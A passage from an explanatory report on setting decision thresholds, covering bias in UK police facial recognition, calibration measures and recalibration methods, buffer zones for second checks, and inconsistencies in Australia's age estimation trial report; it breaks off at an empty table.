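Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software then missed 13.1% of true matches for Black subjects, 8.7% for White subjects and 2.1% for Asian subjects. A false positive can bring an innocent person in the database under suspicion, usually someone from the same group as the person in the search photograph. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which harms victims and the public.

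The cost-based threshold does not apply directly here, because a similarity score is not a probability. Somebody would first have to work out how often a candidate with a given score is the right person, and the test results imply that this rate differs between groups. In 100 searches for White people who are in the database and 100 for White people who are not, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds about seven more true matches and adds almost no false positives. In the same number of searches for Black people, it finds about 12 more true matches and adds between five and six searches with false positives. For Asian people, it finds only one or two more true matches and adds four searches with false positives. The same score is therefore much stronger evidence of a match for some groups than for others, and no single threshold can balance missed matches against false positives in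 the same way for every group.

Who comes under suspicion also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory calculated whose photographs would wrongly come first if the search photographs had the same mix of groups as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of these false candidates but about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Their share of false candidates was 37% when each group had the same number of search photographs.

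False positive rates at the same threshold are probably higher in police use than in the test. The test's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while images from security cameras vary widely. The national database is also about a hundred times as large as the test's, so each search has many more chances to produce a similar-looking stranger.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

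Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the results became public. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a summary of a later inspection, dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

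According to the council's documents, as reported by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from about 14,000 to 3,500. The change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but seriously damaged operational effectiveness, according to the documents. Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now produced little of use.

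We can't tell from these figures how many real suspects the police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. Suppose the share of true matches found fell only from 99% to 92%, as it did in the test when the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9. Then, even if every remaining match was correct, the suspect was in the database in only about 15 of every 100 searches. About 41 of the 56 searches with potential matches at the old threshold would have returned only wrong candidates, and the higher threshold would have removed mainly false leads. But if poor images give true matches low scores, it may also have removed many real suspects. To find out, police would have to record which candidates proved to be right. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors found forces often lacked the information to tell how much face searches helped their investigations.

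The police case for the lower threshold depends largely on human checks. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer examine each potential match, and that investigators must find other evidence before acting on it. If these checks worked perfectly, a false positive would waste only some staff time, while a missed match could leave a violent offender free, so the formula would favour a low threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, so it did not measure how many false positives the checks catch.

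Inspectors found gaps in those checks. Investigators did not always look for corroboration before acting, and about a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspection report on a small number of cases in which excessive reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action". According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and the inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

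Critics of the reversal also dispute how police weighed the different harms. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. He added that false matches also waste police time, so more leads do not necessarily benefit even the police. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Outsiders therefore had little chance to question the trade-off while police were making it.

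The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says the software finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 13.1% overall and 38.5% for Black women. On the test photographs, a threshold of 0.85 would have been a compromise, at which the software found 97.4% of true matches and had a false positive rate of 0.2% overall and 1.2% for Black women.

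Police were still using the Cognitec algorithm in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Home Office and police chiefs were responding to the bias with more staff training, oversight reports and equality assessments until they could replace the algorithm. In November 2026 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objected that police were still searching at "biased settings". The group accepted that facial recognition searches might have a place under limits like those for DNA and fingerprints.

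In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, to start operating in 2026. But its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces can introduce it from 2027. That document also promises a specific law and an independent watchdog. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the new algorithm reports settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. It leaves later changes to those settings to the police as operational policy.

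## Checking calibration at the threshold

A model can be well calibrated on average but badly wrong near its threshold. Suppose the invented clinic, which refers patients whose predicted risk is 20% or more, runs its model on 10,000 patients and later learns who had the disease.

| Stated probability | Patients | Number expected to have it | Number who had it | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
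| 2% | 7,000 | 140 | 140 | 2% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 10% |
| 18% | 500 | 90 | 150 | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The model is exactly right for 95% of patients and 12 percentage points too low for the other 5%, whose predicted risk falls just below the threshold. Its average error is only 0.6 points, but the clinic sends home 500 people with a 30% chance of disease. At the costs used earlier, this loses an average of £100 per person, or £50,000 in all.

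Suppose a second model is well calibrated except when it predicts 50%, where 80% of the patients turn out to be ill. Its average error is 1.5 points, two and a half times the first model's, but it causes no wrong referrals because 50% and 80% are both above the 20% threshold. Selecting the model with the lower average error would therefore give a clinic the harmful one.

### Three measures of miscalibration

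Rossellini and colleagues compare three ways to measure how far a model is from perfect calibration. Let *p* be the stated probability for a case and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Let *r*(*p*) be the observed frequency of disease among cases with stated probability *p*, and let E mean the average over all cases.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency:

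ECE = E|*r*(*p*) − *p*|

*Distance from calibration* is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated:

distance from calibration = min E|*q* − *p*|, over all perfectly calibrated forecasts *q*

*Cutoff calibration error*, which Rossellini and colleagues introduced, compares the total number of predicted and observed positives within an interval of scores. It is the largest difference that any interval gives, as a share of all cases:

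cutoff calibration error = max |E[(*y* − *p*) · 1(*p* in *I*)]|, over all intervals *I*

Here 1(*p* in *I*) is 1 if the score is inside the interval and 0 otherwise. In the clinic's data, any interval that includes 18% contains 60 more ill patients than the model predicted. The cutoff calibration error is therefore 60/10,000, or 0.6 points, the same as the ECE.

The two measures differ when errors in opposite directions lie close together. Suppose a model uses 100 different scores, each for 1% of cases, and the scores alternate between ten points too high and ten points too low. Its ECE is ten points. But within any interval, the errors cancel for all but at most one score, so the cutoff calibration error is only 0.1 points.

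ECE is the strictest of the three, since neither of the others can exceed it, but it can be impossible to estimate. If scores have many decimal places, hardly any two cases share a score, and a single case can't show how often the outcome occurs at that score. Analysts usually group similar scores into bins, but then the estimate depends on how they choose the bins. Bins with few cases also exaggerate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives scores near 50% and each bin holds ten cases, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 percentage points between the scores and the observed frequency.

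Rossellini and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees a low ECE for every possible population must produce forecasts that mostly take a limited number of values. A hospital that rounds its scores to whole percentages meets this condition and can estimate its ECE if it has enough patients at each percentage. The other two measures can be estimated from data even when every score is different.

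### A tiny change that makes every decision wrong

Distance from calibration is easy to estimate, but Rossellini and colleagues use a small example to show that it is a poor guide to decisions. The example starts from the perfectly calibrated but useless forecast described earlier, which gives each of 100 patients a 75% probability of being ill when 75 of them are. Each ill patient's score then drops by a tiny amount, say 0.1 points, to 74.9%, and each healthy patient's score rises by the same amount, to 75.1%. The distance from calibration is at most 0.1 points, because moving every score back by that amount restores perfect calibration.

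At a threshold of 75%, however, the software now refers the 25 healthy patients and sends home the 75 ill ones. Rossellini and colleagues scale the two costs to add up to one, so a threshold of 75% means that a false positive costs 0.75 and a false negative 0.25. The average loss is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8

A doctor who knew what the scores meant could refer every patient scored 74.9% and no patient scored 75.1%, with no loss. Even a constant forecast of 75%, which leads the clinic to refer everyone, has a loss of only 3/16. The problem shows up in both ECE, which jumps from zero to 3/8 + ε, and cutoff calibration error, which rises from zero to just over 3/16.

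The example is contrived, because accidental errors rarely line up so neatly with the truth, but the conflict it illustrates is general. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) points out that measures such as distance from calibration change gradually as the scores change, whereas the loss from a decision jumps when a score crosses the threshold. Such a measure will therefore barely change in some cases where a small change in the scores greatly changes the loss.

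One remedy is to add random noise to the scores before applying the threshold. In the example, noise much larger than ε puts about half of each group on each side of the threshold, which cuts the loss from 3/8 to about 3/16. But noise also blurs real differences. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), the avoidable loss that can remain is roughly σ + ε/σ, where σ is the size of the noise and ε is now an error measure closely related to distance from calibration. The best σ is about √ε, so for an error of 0.0001 the best noise is about one percentage point, which can still leave a loss of about 0.02. A clinic would also have to explain to patients why it had randomised their referrals, so correcting the scores is usually better.

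Rossellini and colleagues also simulated less extreme cases. In each of 100 runs, they fitted a standard S-shaped curve to 500 cases and made decisions at a threshold of 35%. The true relationship was curved to varying degrees across the runs. Low ECE and low cutoff calibration error were each associated with small avoidable losses. Distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with those losses.

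### What a low cutoff calibration error guarantees

Suppose the clinic considers referring patients at 15% instead of 20%. This would change the decision only for patients who score between 15% and 20%. With the costs scaled to add up to one, the gain from referring them is the sum of *y* − 0.20 over these patients, divided by the number of all patients. Because their stated probabilities *p* are below 20%, this gain cannot exceed the sum of *y* − *p* over the same patients, divided by the same number. This upper bound is the calibration error over one interval, so the gain cannot exceed the cutoff calibration error. The same reasoning works for a higher threshold.

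The cutoff calibration error is 0.006 and the costs add up to £1,000, so moving the threshold can save the clinic at most £6 per patient, or £60,000 for all 10,000 patients. Lowering the threshold to 18% saves £50,000.

The theorem of Rossellini and colleagues allows an avoidable loss of up to twice the cutoff calibration error, because it covers all *monotone* rules, including those that refer people with low scores and send home people with high ones. The reversed-decision example needs the factor of two, because its avoidable loss of 3/8 is almost exactly twice its cutoff calibration error.

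Estimating the measure takes a few lines of code. Sort the cases by score, keep a running total of *y* − *p* that starts at zero, subtract the lowest value of the total from the highest and divide by the number of cases. (Cases with the same score must enter the total together.) Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimate from *n* cases is within

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √*n*

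of the true value. This formula is very cautious. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence it allows an error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about five million cases. Typical errors are far smaller. For a single interval chosen in advance, the standard error with 10,000 cases is at most about half a point if the model is well calibrated. Searching for the worst interval does push the estimate up, so even a perfect model will score above zero. To see by how much, an analyst can draw random outcomes from the model's own probabilities a few hundred times and recalculate the measure each time.

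A low cutoff calibration error still allows large errors in a narrow range of scores. The average gap within an interval can be as large as the cutoff calibration error divided by the share of cases in the interval. An error of 0.6 points therefore allows a gap of 12 points for 5% of patients, as at the clinic, or 60 points for 1%. The guarantee also compares the clinic's rule only with other uses of the same score, so a different model might do much better.

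It also does not cover rules that are not monotone, such as taking an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues use this example to defend the restriction, and that rule would be absurd, but other non-monotone rules can make sense when software handles some cases differently. Suppose the software assigns a 15% risk to every patient whose blood test is missing, and 40% of these patients are ill. The clinic should then refer patients at exactly 15% as well as those at 20% or more, which no single threshold can achieve.

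*Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu proposed in 2024, takes all such rules into account. It is the largest reduction in loss that anyone could achieve by reinterpreting the scores, across all ways of weighting the errors. Like ECE, it cannot in general be estimated from a finite sample. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked which restrictions on the rules make estimation possible. Restricting the reinterpretation to increasing functions works, as does limiting the referred scores to a fixed number of separate intervals. Two intervals would cover the missing blood tests, and the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of intervals. Requiring only that the reinterpretation change smoothly with the score is not enough, because a smooth curve can cross the threshold any number of times.

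For increasing functions, Gopalan and colleagues show that calibration decision loss lies roughly between the square of the cutoff calibration error and the error itself. A model with a decision loss of 0.01 might therefore have a cutoff calibration error of around 0.1. A clinic that only wants to know whether another threshold would work better can use either measure, but a clinic that tells patients their probabilities should prefer the cutoff calibration error. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that other researchers developed an essentially identical measure called "proper calibration". *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the idea to systems with more than two categories.

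### Correcting the scores

*Recalibration* replaces each score with a corrected one, using cases whose outcomes are known. The two best-known methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*·*p*))

A program tries values of *a* and *b* until it finds the pair that makes the observed outcomes most probable. It then applies the curve to each new score.

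Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the cases by score and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two into one group and uses the group's average outcome as the estimate. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next. Suppose six patients, in order of score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second patient's 1 is higher than the third's 0, so the algorithm merges them at 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth patient's 0, so it merges all three at 1/3. The final estimates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

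Applied to the clinic's 10,000 patients, the two methods give very different results.

| Original score | Observed frequency | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3.7% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.6% | 10% |
| 18% | 30% | 11.3% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 58.5% | 50% |

Isotonic regression corrects the 18% score and leaves the others unchanged. Platt scaling moves the 18% score in the wrong direction and raises the ECE from 0.6 to 3.2 points, because no curve of its shape fits these four frequencies. Fitting the curve to the log-odds of the scores, a common variation, does better here but raises the 18% score only to about 20%.

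Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common scores in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated by all three measures, even with infinite data. For isotonic regression, they prove that cutoff calibration error shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, for any population. Their bound on this error is even looser than the one for estimating it. With 10,000 cases, it guarantees only that the error is below about 35 points, so it is a reason to choose isotonic regression but does not show that a particular model is well calibrated.

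Two later results strengthen the case for isotonic regression. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no other increasing correction achieves a lower loss on the data used for fitting, however the two kinds of error are weighted. With enough data, this also holds approximately for new cases, so clinics with different thresholds can share one set of corrected scores. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) settles a previously open question by proving that, for yes-or-no outcomes, isotonic regression also brings ECE towards zero as data accumulate.

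Platt scaling remains useful when data are scarce, because it estimates only two numbers. In the example with six patients, isotonic regression gives one patient a probability of 0% and two a probability of 100%, which are not credible with so little data. As a compromise, Rossellini and colleagues suggest using Platt scaling only if the cutoff calibration error afterwards is below a chosen tolerance, and otherwise giving every case the overall average. But with 10,000 cases, their suggested tolerance would be 22 points. Hardly any model would exceed that, and one that did would no longer distinguish between patients.

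Isotonic regression also gives whole groups of patients the same corrected score, so if a refit moves a group's score across the threshold, say from 19.8% to 20.3%, everyone in the group changes category at once.

The threshold should be checked again after recalibration. If it was set by weighing the consequences of false positives against those of false negatives, it should stay where it is, and the patients who change category are the ones whose scores were wrong. A threshold chosen by trial on the old scores may no longer give the intended results. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a model called Laya, which answered only when its confidence was 0.9 or more. Before recalibration, Laya answered 34% of items and got 16% of those wrong. With the same threshold after recalibration, it answered 29% and got 5.8% of those wrong.

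A correction based on the score alone also misses differences between cases with the same score. Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance*, found that the share of positives at a given score depended on the model's uncertainty. One reason is that scores tend to be too extreme when the model has little evidence about a type of case, and the true rate is likely to be closer to the overall average. One of their methods fits isotonic regression separately for each level of uncertainty, then applies a single threshold to the corrected scores. On three real datasets, their methods found 25% to 40% more of the positives than a threshold on the score alone, at the same high precision.

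### When only the size of the error is known

An organisation may suspect that its scores are wrong without having the data to correct them. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive the safest threshold when only a bound α on the miscalibration is known. For each possible threshold, they find the largest loss it could incur compared with the threshold that would have been best in hindsight, then choose the threshold for which this loss is smallest.

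Suppose the costs imply a threshold of 5%, and the true rate at any score may be up to eight points higher or lower than stated. Should a doctor treat a patient who scores 4%? The true rate could be as high as 12%, in which case withholding treatment is a mistake by seven points. It could also be as low as zero, but then treatment is a mistake by only five points, because a rate cannot be negative. Treating is therefore safer. The two possible mistakes are equal at a score of 2%, where the true rate lies between 0% and 10%. In general, if *t* is the threshold that the costs imply, the safest threshold is

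- 0 if *t* is below α/2
- 2*t* − α if *t* is between α/2 and α
- *t* if *t* is between α and 1 − α

Above 1 − α the rule is the mirror image, and the threshold moves up.

If the bound applies to ECE instead, the threshold shifts more, because a small average error could come from very large errors in a few patients. For *t* below α, the new threshold is 1 + α − α/*t* or the lowest possible score, whichever is higher. With *t* at 5%, an ECE bound of 5.1% lowers the threshold to 3.1%, and a bound of 5.3% means treating almost everyone.

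The method leaves a threshold unchanged unless it is close to 0 or 1. The clinic's worst error is 12 points and its threshold is 20%, so the formula keeps the threshold at 20% and the 500 patients still go home. Without knowing the direction of the error, the clinic has as much reason to raise the threshold as to lower it. A modest amount of data on patients near the threshold would help the clinic more than the bound does.

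Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, predicting death within six months. Their model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had lacked oxygen before or at admission. For these patients, using the model at some thresholds was worse than treating everyone or no one. The cautious threshold for an ECE bound of 0.2 practically eliminated this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming so large an error removed much of the model's benefit. The version based on the largest error at any single score often did more harm than good. The largest errors occurred at high scores, where there were few patients, and correcting for them changed sound decisions at low scores.

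### Testing the range around the threshold

Since overall measures can miss an error that affects few cases, an organisation should also test the scores near its threshold. It should choose the range of scores, or *band*, before looking at the outcomes, and use a separate band on each side of the threshold. For the clinic, suitable bands might be 15% to just under 20%, and 20% to 25%. A single band from 15% to 25% could look perfectly calibrated even if 25% of the patients just below the threshold were ill and only 15% of those just above it.

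The next step is to find out what happened to the people in each band, including those the system rejected. A clinic that investigates only the patients it refers cannot learn how many of the others were ill. It can also refer a random sample of patients from just below the threshold, which has little downside because referring and not referring are nearly equally good choices for them.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for supervising automated decisions in hospitals, recommends running new software in a "shadow mode" in which it records its verdicts but takes no action. Clinicians who did not design the rules then judge a sample of the cases, with extra ones drawn from near the threshold. The framework suggests a few hundred cases per unit and type of decision as a working minimum, but warns that nobody has validated this number. Clinicians' judgements are a reasonable standard for whether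 an alert was appropriate, but only tests or follow-up can show whether a patient had a disease.

With the outcomes in hand, count the positives in each band and report an interval as well as the observed frequency. For a frequency *r* among *n* cases, an approximate 95% interval is

*r* ± 1.96 · √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

The table shows how many cases this requires when the frequency is near 30%.

| Precision | Cases needed in the band | Cases needed in all if the band holds 5% of them |
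|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 1,600 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 6,500 |
| ±3 points | about 900 | 18,000 |
| ±1 point | about 8,100 | 161,000 |

Collecting extra cases near the threshold avoids most of the cost in the last column. The precision needed also depends on how far the frequency is from the threshold. Of the clinic's 500 patients at 18%, 150 were ill, which gives an interval from 26% to 34%. The whole interval is above 20%, so the clinic already knows it should refer these patients. If the interval had run from 17% to 23%, the right category would remain uncertain, but choosing the wrong one would probably cost no more than about £30 per patient. Whether more data are worth collecting would then depend on how many patients are affected.

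The simple formula fails when a band contains very few positives or very few negatives. If none of 30 patients is ill, it gives an interval of zero width, although the true rate could still be 9%. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, finds that methods from both main schools of statistics give poor estimates in such cases and that there is no simple solution. Exact binomial intervals at least do not shrink to zero width.

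The same count works for scores that are not probabilities. An age-checking company can take everyone whose estimated age is between 18 and 19 and count how many are really over 18.

Organisations should repeat the test for each important subgroup, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model gives a score of 18% to equal numbers of men and women, and 8% of those men and 28% of those women are ill, it looks perfectly calibrated at that score but puts the women in the wrong category. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) found a similar problem in two models that fill in the fields of a medical record by choosing from fixed options. Across all fields, their ECEs were 0.022 and 0.026. But when one of them reported whether a tumour had invaded bone, its average stated probability was 84.5% and it was right only 50.3% of the time.

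Each subgroup needs its own sample, so estimating the rate to within ±3 points in each of five groups takes about 4,500 cases in the band instead of 900. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true rate by chance, so an unexpected result in one small group should be checked with a second sample before anyone changes the threshold.

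A model that passes the test can fail it later or somewhere else. Rothblum and Yona cite a study that tested the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and strokes, on patients of British general practices. The score overestimated their risk so much that using it at thresholds of about 20% and higher was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The test therefore needs repeating at regular intervals and whenever the model, its inputs or the people it assesses change.

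## Buffer zones and referral to a second check

Even with well-calibrated scores, a system will often put cases near its threshold in the wrong category. It can instead leave these cases uncategorized and send them to a second check, such as a blood test for a patient or an identity document for a website visitor. The range of scores sent to a second check is the *buffer zone*. Shop assistants follow the same principle when they ask only young-looking customers for identification.

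### When a second check is worth its cost

Researchers call the possibility of withholding a category the *reject option*. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, trace it to Chow, who used it to make character recognition more accurate in 1957 and studied the trade-off between accuracy and the number of cases withheld in 1970.

At the invented clinic, an unnecessary referral to a specialist costs c_FP = £200 and a missed case costs c_FN = £800. Suppose the clinic can also order a blood test that costs *d* and always gives the right answer. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*, the test is cheaper than sending her home if *d* is less than the expected cost of doing so, *p* · c_FN. It is cheaper than referring her if *d* is less than (1 − *p*) · c_FP. The clinic should therefore test her when

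*d* / c_FN < *p* < 1 − *d* / c_FP

| Cost of the test | Lower edge of the zone | Upper edge of the zone | Saving for a patient at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 5% | 80% | £120 |
| £80 | 10% | 60% | £80 |
| £120 | 15% | 40% | £40 |
| £160 | 20% | 20% | £0 |

The zone disappears when the test costs £160, because that is the average cost of either choice for a patient at the 20% threshold. In general, it disappears when the test's cost *d* reaches c_FP · c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN).

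With a £40 test, the zone extends 60 points above the threshold but only 15 points below it. The test stops being worthwhile sooner below the threshold because the expected cost of sending a patient home falls by £8 for each percentage point below it, while the expected cost of referring her falls by only £2 for each point above it. The zone should therefore be equally wide on both sides only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

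In the calibration example, 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients had a 10% chance of disease, 500 had a 30% chance and 500 had a 50% chance. Testing these 3,000 patients at £40 each costs £120,000. Without the test, the best decisions for them would cost £280,000 on average. The buffer zone also sends the 30% group for testing, even if nobody has noticed that the model wrongly scored them at 18%.

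Real tests make errors, which narrows the zone. If the £40 test misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, it is worth ordering when the probability of illness is between 8% and 54%, compared with 5% to 80% for a test that makes no errors. The range shrinks to between 16% and 26% when both error rates are 30%, and disappears when they reach 37.5%. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent of the model's.

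### Setting the edges without knowing the costs

Many organisations cannot quantify the harm each mistake causes. They can instead use a target error rate to set the edges of a buffer zone. The methods for doing this offer different guarantees.

| Method | What it requires | Result for each case | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band | A limit and the σ of the measurement error | Accepted or not accepted | Items that violate the limit rarely pass, whatever their true value |
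| Selective classification | Cases with known outcomes and a target error rate | One category or none | The average error rate among categorised cases meets the target |
| Conformal prediction | Cases with known outcomes and a target success rate | A set of possible categories | The set includes the true category often enough, averaged over all cases |

A *guard band* is a gap between the legal or technical limit and the results that an inspector accepts. A common width is 2σ. In the JCGM guide's example of a drinks container, this raises the lowest acceptable result from 490 to 507.2 kilopascals. The container tested at 509.7, so it would still pass. If σ is correct and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a container whose true strength is at or below the limit would pass at most 2.3% of the time. For age estimates with a σ of 2.5 years, a 2σ guard band means accepting only visitors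 who appear to be 23 or older.

This guarantee holds even for someone one day short of 18. But it only limits the proportion of minors who pass, so most of the people who pass could still be minors. At the school open day described earlier, where the average age is 16, a visitor with an estimate of 23 has a 55% chance of being under 18. The chance is this high because hardly any adults attend, even though few minors there would get such a high estimate.

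*Selective classification* starts from the error rate that an organisation will tolerate among the cases it categorises. In an example from Ndaoud and colleagues, the scores of low-risk and high-risk cases follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups are equally common, the best single threshold puts 15.9% of cases in the wrong category. To reduce this to 5% of the categorised cases, the organisation has to withhold the category for every score from about 0.1 to 1.9, which is 43% of all cases. Ndaoud and colleagues prove that the share withheld can become negligible for very strict targets if the groups are far enough apart, but it can be large at an ordinary target, as in this example.

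The average error rate for categorised cases is 5%, but cases just outside the buffer zone have a 14% chance of being wrong. Much safer cases further away bring down the average. Chow's rule controls the risk at the edge of the zone instead of the average. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the rule produces exactly this zone when the penalty for a second check is 14% of the penalty for a mistake.

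The clinic's zone should include patients with a predicted probability of 20%, where its two choices have the same expected harm and a second check helps most. Ndaoud and colleagues centre their zone on 50% because they count both kinds of mistake equally. That centre doesn't suit the clinic, since a zone from 30% to 70% would leave out the patients at 20%.

*Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of categories (Ndaoud and colleagues cite work by Vovk and others from 1999 and 2005). Suppose the clinic wants the set to include the truth 95% of the time. For each past patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave the true category. It then finds a value *q* so that about 95% of these results are at most *q*. The set for a new patient contains every category for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most *q*. A patient whose set contains both "ill" and "healthy" goes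 to the second check. The 95% guarantee requires new patients to resemble the past ones, but the model need not be well calibrated.

In the clinic's data, *q* is 0.5, so patients with a score of 50% get both categories and everyone else gets only "healthy". The sets include the true category for 95.1% of patients, as guaranteed. But among the 500 patients the model scored at 18%, just below the threshold, the set is right only 70% of the time. The other 30% are ill, and none of them gets the second check. The overall rate stays high because the sets are right more often for the 7,000 easy cases scored at 2%.

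The clinic can fix this by repeating the calculation with past patients who scored between 15% and 20%. That gives a *q* of 0.82 and returns both categories for all 500. The guarantee then applies to this range of scores, but the clinic needs enough known outcomes within it.

### Australia's trial of age estimation

Before Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, its government funded a trial of age checks. The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British organisation that ran the trial, tested software from thirteen companies on a sample of mostly school students, with the rest being "mystery shoppers". Its report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), describes how well the software estimated age. The report gives the number of face tests as 27,457 in one place and 28,514 in another.

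The detailed results combine data from seven companies for a minimum age of 13 and six for a minimum age of 16. The table shows the share of tests in which the software judged a person of each age to be old enough.

| Actual age | Passed as 13 or over | Passed as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 11 | 47% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
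| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 19 | 99.6% (19 and over) | 94% |
| 20 | 99.6% (19 and over) | 96% |
| 21 and over | 99.6% (19 and over) | 99% |

At the 16 threshold, 73% of 15-year-olds passed and 14% of 16-year-olds did not. If the software were as likely to underestimate ages as to overestimate them, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. Even among 14-year-olds, 59% passed, so the typical estimate for them was at least a year too high. The pass rates and the spread of errors in the trial's table suggest that the software overestimated the age of 14- and 15-year-olds by roughly two years on average.

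A website that bought the best software could do better than these combined figures. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, while the combined average for 15-year-olds was about three years. But the results for the 16 threshold exclude two companies because they consistently performed poorly and, according to the trial, would have unfairly skewed the results. Excluding them makes sense for judging the better products, but a website may have bought one of the worse ones. Two of the remaining companies also did badly with people over 16. The result for 15-year-olds is based on 374 tests, enough to show that far more than half passed.

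### Where the report contradicts itself

Several statements in the trial report's text do not match its own tables or charts.

| Subject | In the text | In the tables or charts |
|---|---|---|
| 13-year-olds refused at the 13 threshold | 22% | 23.6% |
| 11- and 12-year-olds at the 13 threshold | "reliably rejected" | 47% and 63% passed |
| 16-year-olds refused at the 16 threshold | 8.5% | 13.9% |
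| 17-year-olds refused at the 16 threshold | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Ages at which over 95% pass the 16 threshold | 19 and over | 98% at 18, but 94% at 19 |
| Number of face tests | 27,457 | 28,514 |

The organisers have not published an explanation. *Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, repeats both totals. In September 2026, the only erratum on the web page for *Part D* was about the markets that one company's product can serve, and the erratum on the page for *Part A* was about the kind of data that Snap uses. The organisers may have added data after writing parts of the text, which would explain the two totals, but about 4% more tests would hardly raise the share of refused 16-year-olds from 8.5% to 13.9%. The tables are probably the better guide, since they give the sample for each age and their pass and refusal rates add up to 100%.

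The Age Check Certification Scheme also mistakenly concludes that a website needing 95% accuracy should admit only people whose *estimated* age is at least 16, because the pass rate at the 13 threshold exceeded 95% only for people aged 16 or older. That rule would refuse many more of the 13-year-olds who are entitled to enter. Judging by the results for the 16 threshold, roughly 38% of 13-year-olds would pass instead of 76%, and the others could get in only through a second check. The report's executive summary correctly says that a buffer makes wrongful refusals inevitable and that other methods must correct them.

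The same results cast doubt on how well a buffer would keep younger children out. According to the report, wrongful admissions at the 13 threshold "tend to zero" once the age reaches 16. Yet 25% of tests on children under 13 gave a result of 16 or over. The gap is large, though the comparison is inexact because the companies in the two sets of results differ.

### Accepting at 21 and refusing below 15

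For a minimum age of 18, the Age Check Certification Scheme gives the example of a service that accepts people whose estimated age is 21 or over, refuses those estimated to be under 15 and makes extra checks on the rest. The trial did not publish results for this rule. The table gives calculated results for a σ of 2.5 years, first with errors centred on zero and then, in the last column, with software that also adds two years to every estimate.

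| Actual age | Accepted | Second check | Refused | Accepted if the software adds two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
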